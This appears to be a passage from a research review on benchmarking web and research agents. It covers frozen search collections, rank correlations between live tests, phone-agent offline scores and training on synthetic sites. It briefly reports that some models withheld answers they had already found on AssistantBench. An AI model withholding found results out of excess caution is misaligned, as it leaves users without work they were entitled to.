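Bosse and colleagues wrote 89 research tasks, such as finding the number of recalls in one class of medical devices or tracing a claim to its original source. The agents had two tools, one for searching Google and one for opening a page and returning its text. In the frozen version, called RetroSearch, a search works as follows:

1. The software sends the agent's query to Google.
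2. It drops every result for which it has no stored copy, either in its own database or in a public archive.
3. A language model writes new snippets from the stored text.
4. The agent receives the list in Google's usual format.

The researchers filled the database in advance by running many searches on each topic. A typical task has between 10,000 and 111,000 stored pages, depending on its type, so an agent has plenty of freedom in how it searches. But Google still chooses and orders the results, so a change in its ranking could alter a score even though the stored pages stay the same.

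Eleven model set-ups attempted each task twice in each setting within two months. Scores run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the squared difference between a model's two ranks, with tied models sharing the average rank.

| Model | Live score | Stored score | Live rank | Stored rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
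| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.39 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | 4 | 1.5 | 6.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.41 | 0.34 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

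Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. For *n* models,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here the squared differences add up to 16.5 and *n* is 11, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 16.5) / (11 × 120) = 0.925

Treating the tie exactly gives a correlation of 0.92. This is close agreement, but part of it comes from the four weak models at the bottom, which almost any test would rank there. Among the top seven models, the correlation is 0.74.

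The absolute scores agree less well. The average was 0.39 live and 0.35 on stored pages, and nine of the eleven set-ups did worse on stored pages, probably because some pages were missing. Bosse and colleagues point out that missing pages can also make a task easier, because it is easier to predict which pages lead to the right answer than to collect all the misleading ones.

### A fixed collection in place of the web

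Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, also froze the search engine. They started with BrowseComp's 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts and kept 830 for which people had confirmed that stored pages support the answer. The collection's 100,195 documents are a mix of evidence and distracting pages found by searching for parts of each question.

BrowseComp-Plus did not test the same agents on the live web, so its results can't show whether the scores match live ones. They do show how much a research agent's score depends on its search engine. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, a standard method that matches words, and 70.1% with a neural search model that compares meanings. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% correctly when it received all the evidence directly, compared with 14.6% when it searched with BM25.

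Changing the search engine also changed the ranking. Among the eight strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fourth with BM25 to last with the neural search, while Claude Sonnet 4 rose from last to fourth. GPT-5, o3 and the open model gpt-oss-120b stayed in the top three. A live test that relies on a commercial search engine therefore ranks models partly by how well they work with that engine, which may change without notice.

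Chen and colleagues also tested whether 100,000 documents are enough by enlarging the collection to 9.8 million, about 98 times the original size (they report ten times). Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the neural search but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. They conclude that the larger collection doesn't change the ranking of search methods or agents. The neural search did stay ahead, but the experiment covered only two agents, and with BM25 the ranking of those two reversed. Neither agent scored above 11%, so the experiment is weak evidence about strong agents.

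Researchers have kept building tests on fixed collections. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) offers search over two large public crawls of the web, and *CORE* (2026) tests research agents on a version of the BrowseComp questions with 553 million documents. FutureSearch's *evals* page lists a forecasting test from summer 2026 in which agents researched 2,386 questions in a frozen collection.

### Why results for reading may not apply to forms

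A stored article contains the same text as the live one did, however the agent reached it. If one page is missing, another may state the same fact. With a form, however, the next page depends on everything the agent has entered. A truck rental form with 50 pick-up places, 60 dates and four truck sizes leads to 12,000 different result pages. The agent needs one specific page, and a page from another company can't replace it.

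The live runs by Bosse and colleagues also left out most of what makes live websites difficult to operate. In both settings, software fetched each page and converted it to plain text, so the agents never had to close a pop-up or set a date in a calendar. In the live setting, the software used a commercial scraping service when a page was hard to reach. Bosse and colleagues list the lack of interaction with page interfaces as a limitation and expect it to matter more as agents get better at operating them.

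The correlation of 0.92 is good evidence that stored text can replace live text when ranking research agents, but not that a replica of a booking form can replace the real one. The closest comparison for clicking and typing is by Zheng and colleagues, who found a large gap between recorded and live scores.

### How well live tests agree with each other

Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows how far live tests agree with each other on the ranking of agents. It has no self-hosted websites, so it can't show directly whether self-hosted and live tests rank agents alike. Agreement among live tests still matters to that question, because if two live tests rank the same agents differently, no self-hosted test can match both.

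Kapoor and colleagues ran the Browser Use harness on 33 AssistantBench tasks and all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks. They also ran SeeAct on the Online-Mind2Web tasks. The table gives percentage scores for models from 2025. It leaves out DeepSeek R1, which ran in different versions, and Claude Opus 4.1, which ran only on AssistantBench.

| Model | AssistantBench, Browser Use | Online-Mind2Web, Browser Use | Online-Mind2Web, SeeAct |
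|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 38.8 | 29.0 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.2 | 32.0 | 42.3 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 28.1 | 18.3 | 31.7 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 23.8 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.4 | 36.3 | 30.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.7 | 38.3 | 28.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high effort | 13.1 | 39.3 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.6 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.0 | 32.3 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not tested | 40.0 | 36.7 |
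| Claude Sonnet 4, high effort | not tested | 39.3 | 36.7 |

When agents use Browser Use on both tests, the rank correlation across the nine shared set-ups is −0.46. Two unrelated rankings would give a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in five, so this result doesn't show that the order truly reverses, but it shows no sign of agreement either. Rankings also differ between harnesses on the same tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, the correlation between the SeeAct and Browser Use rankings is 0.04 across ten set-ups, and GPT-5 ranks first with SeeAct but sixth with Browser Use.

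Surprisingly, the results for AssistantBench with Browser Use and Online-Mind2Web with SeeAct agree best, with a correlation of 0.91 across eight set-ups, even though they differ in both tasks and harness. The results for Online-Mind2Web with Browser Use don't fit, as OpenAI's reasoning models did poorly there. The reason is unclear, since o3 and GPT-5 scored highest on AssistantBench with the same harness. Most configurations ran only once, and 33 tasks is a small sample, so some of the pattern may be chance.

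AssistantBench instructs agents not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that some models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, then withheld answers even when they had found the necessary information. Scores on AssistantBench therefore depend partly on how a model interprets that instruction.

The tests by Awadallah and colleagues agree better. They ran seven agents on WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench, their own set of live tasks:

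| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, their harness | 93.4% | 83.4% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5, marked screenshots | 90.6% | 57.7% | 45.1% |
| Fara1.5-27B | 89.3% | 72.3% | 40.2% |
| Fara1.5-9B | 86.6% | 63.4% | 32.3% |
| Fara1.5-4B | 80.8% | 57.3% | 27.4% |
| o3, marked screenshots | 79.3% | 55.4% | 35.0% |
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% | 24.1% |

WebVoyager's ranking of the seven agents correlates at 0.89 with each of the other two rankings, which correlate at 0.75 with each other. But three of the agents are the same model in different sizes, a fourth is its predecessor, and the GPT-5.4 agent produced much of their training data. Agents this closely related have an obvious order, so their rankings are more likely to agree than those of unrelated agents.

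Scores differ widely between environments, and the size of the gap depends on the agent. From WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web, the GPT-5.4 agent's score drops 10 points and Fara-7B's drops 39, so subtracting a fixed number from a WebVoyager score cannot predict an Online-Mind2Web score. Scores on the same test also depend on the set-up. GPT-5 scored 57.7% on Online-Mind2Web here, but 42.3% and 32.0% in the two harnesses that Kapoor and colleagues used.

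It is therefore risky to compare live and self-hosted rankings using companies' own model reports, because each company usually chooses its own harness, and changing the harness alone removed the agreement on Online-Mind2Web. There is also little direct evidence on whether live and self-hosted rankings agree. Three models kept their order between *WebForge* and an independent set of browsing tasks, but three are too few to support a conclusion, and the close match between *WARC-Bench* and *WebArena* involved no live sites.

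### Offline and online scores on phones

Studies of phone agents test more directly whether scores on recorded tasks predict success in working software. *UI-S1* compares three scores on recorded phone tasks with success on AndroidWorld, which runs working apps. Two are ordinary offline scores. The third, semi-online performance, keeps the model's own earlier output in the history instead of the annotator's and stops the task at the first action that doesn't match the recording. This score is the mean of the average share of each task the model completed and the share of tasks it finished.

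The study reports that, in a straight-line fit, the semi-online score accounts for 93.4% of the variation in AndroidWorld scores (R² = 0.934), while the two offline scores account for 47.0% and 39.8%. Offline scores can mislead when models are compared. AgentCPM-GUI-8B and UI-TARS-7B matched similar shares of recorded steps (69.2% and 72.5%), but UI-TARS-7B completed about twice as many tasks in working apps (33.0%, compared with 16.4%).

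The R² of 0.934 is probably too high as a general figure. The main results in *UI-S1* list both scores for six open models from other developers and the study's own final model, and across these seven R² is only about 0.59. Much of the difference comes from Qwen2.5VL-32B, which has a middling semi-online score but completed 31.5% of the AndroidWorld tasks, nearly as many as the best model. An agent that takes good routes the annotator didn't record would produce this pattern, because semi-online scoring still stops at the first mismatch.

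Training on recordings showed a similar gap. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning raised a model's step success on recorded tasks from 52.7% to 59.0%, but its AndroidWorld success rose only from 14.9% to 15.7%, a gain of about one of the 116 tasks. Training that included the model's own history in its input raised the two scores to 66.8% and 30.4%.

All of this evidence comes from phones, and it may understate the problem on websites, where pages usually offer more valid actions.

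### Training on synthetic sites

Practice on artificial sites could help agents on live ones even if the scores don't match, because a simulation that is far too easy as a test could still teach useful skills. The table gives the gains from such practice in three studies from 2026. The first row follows from the results that Kar and colleagues report for artificial sites.

| Study | Training | Test | Gain |
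|---|---|---|---|
| Kar and colleagues | Sites written by a coding agent | Online-Mind2Web, WebTailBench and DeepShop, all live | 10.6, 11.7 and 10.1 points |
| Awadallah and colleagues | Mostly live sites, with six replicas | Online-Mind2Web, WebVoyager and WebTailBench, all live | 29.3, 13.1 and 8.2 points over Fara-7B |
| *WebWorld* (2026) | A model that simulates web pages | MiniWoB++ and *WebArena*, neither live | 9.9% and 10.9% |

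Kar and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of transfer to live sites because they tested the same model before and after training. However, part of the gain probably comes from the earlier imitation stage.

The larger gains in the second row are much weaker evidence about synthetic sites. Only 12.8% of the training examples came from the replicas, while 60% came from runs on the web. Awadallah and colleagues also used a stronger teacher and better checks on its work than they had for Fara-7B. They suggest that the replicas and the improved task generator together explain the large gain on Online-Mind2Web, but the comparison between model generations can't separate these causes.

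The live tests also don't cover some actions that the Fara1.5 models were trained to take on replicas. The replicas let an agent send an email or complete a booking, which the researchers didn't allow during training on live sites. In the live tests, whenever a model asks the user for permission, the harness tells it to continue without taking any irreversible step, so the tests can't measure whether it learned to complete a booking properly. Measuring that would require a safe place to submit the form, such as a replica that was not used in training.

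*WebWorld* used its simulator to produce 8,000 practice runs for an 8-billion-parameter model, whose gains on *WebArena* were largest on the forum (18.3%) and GitLab (12.0%). *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) trained a small agent on synthetic sites whose tasks and rewards had passed automatic checks. Its gains were also uneven, largest on WebShop and MiniWoB++, which most resemble the training sites, and smaller on *WebArena*-style tasks. If transfer depends on similarity, a gain on one simulated test is weak evidence of a gain on live sites.

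One response is to make the training sites resemble particular real ones. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), GPT-5.2 rebuilds a site from screenshots as a working application with its own database, so an agent can practise without affecting the original. This should help most with layout, because screenshots don't show how a site handles an invalid date or a sold-out truck, and the coding model has to invent those rules.

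Another approach is to test agents separately on familiar and unfamiliar sites. *SynWeaver* (2026) creates its training data on *WebArena*'s five sites, then tests agents on 226 tasks from those sites and 388 live WebVoyager tasks. A gain only on the first set would suggest that the agent had learned those particular sites, while a gain on both would suggest more general skills.

The choice of live sites also limits what such tests can show. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) creates 11,663 runs on 29 generated sites and trains agents on only one of the parallel runs for each task, to avoid near-duplicates. It then tests them on only nine of WebVoyager's 15 sites, because the others often denied access or showed a CAPTCHA mid-task. The test therefore measures transfer only to live sites that don't often block automated agents.
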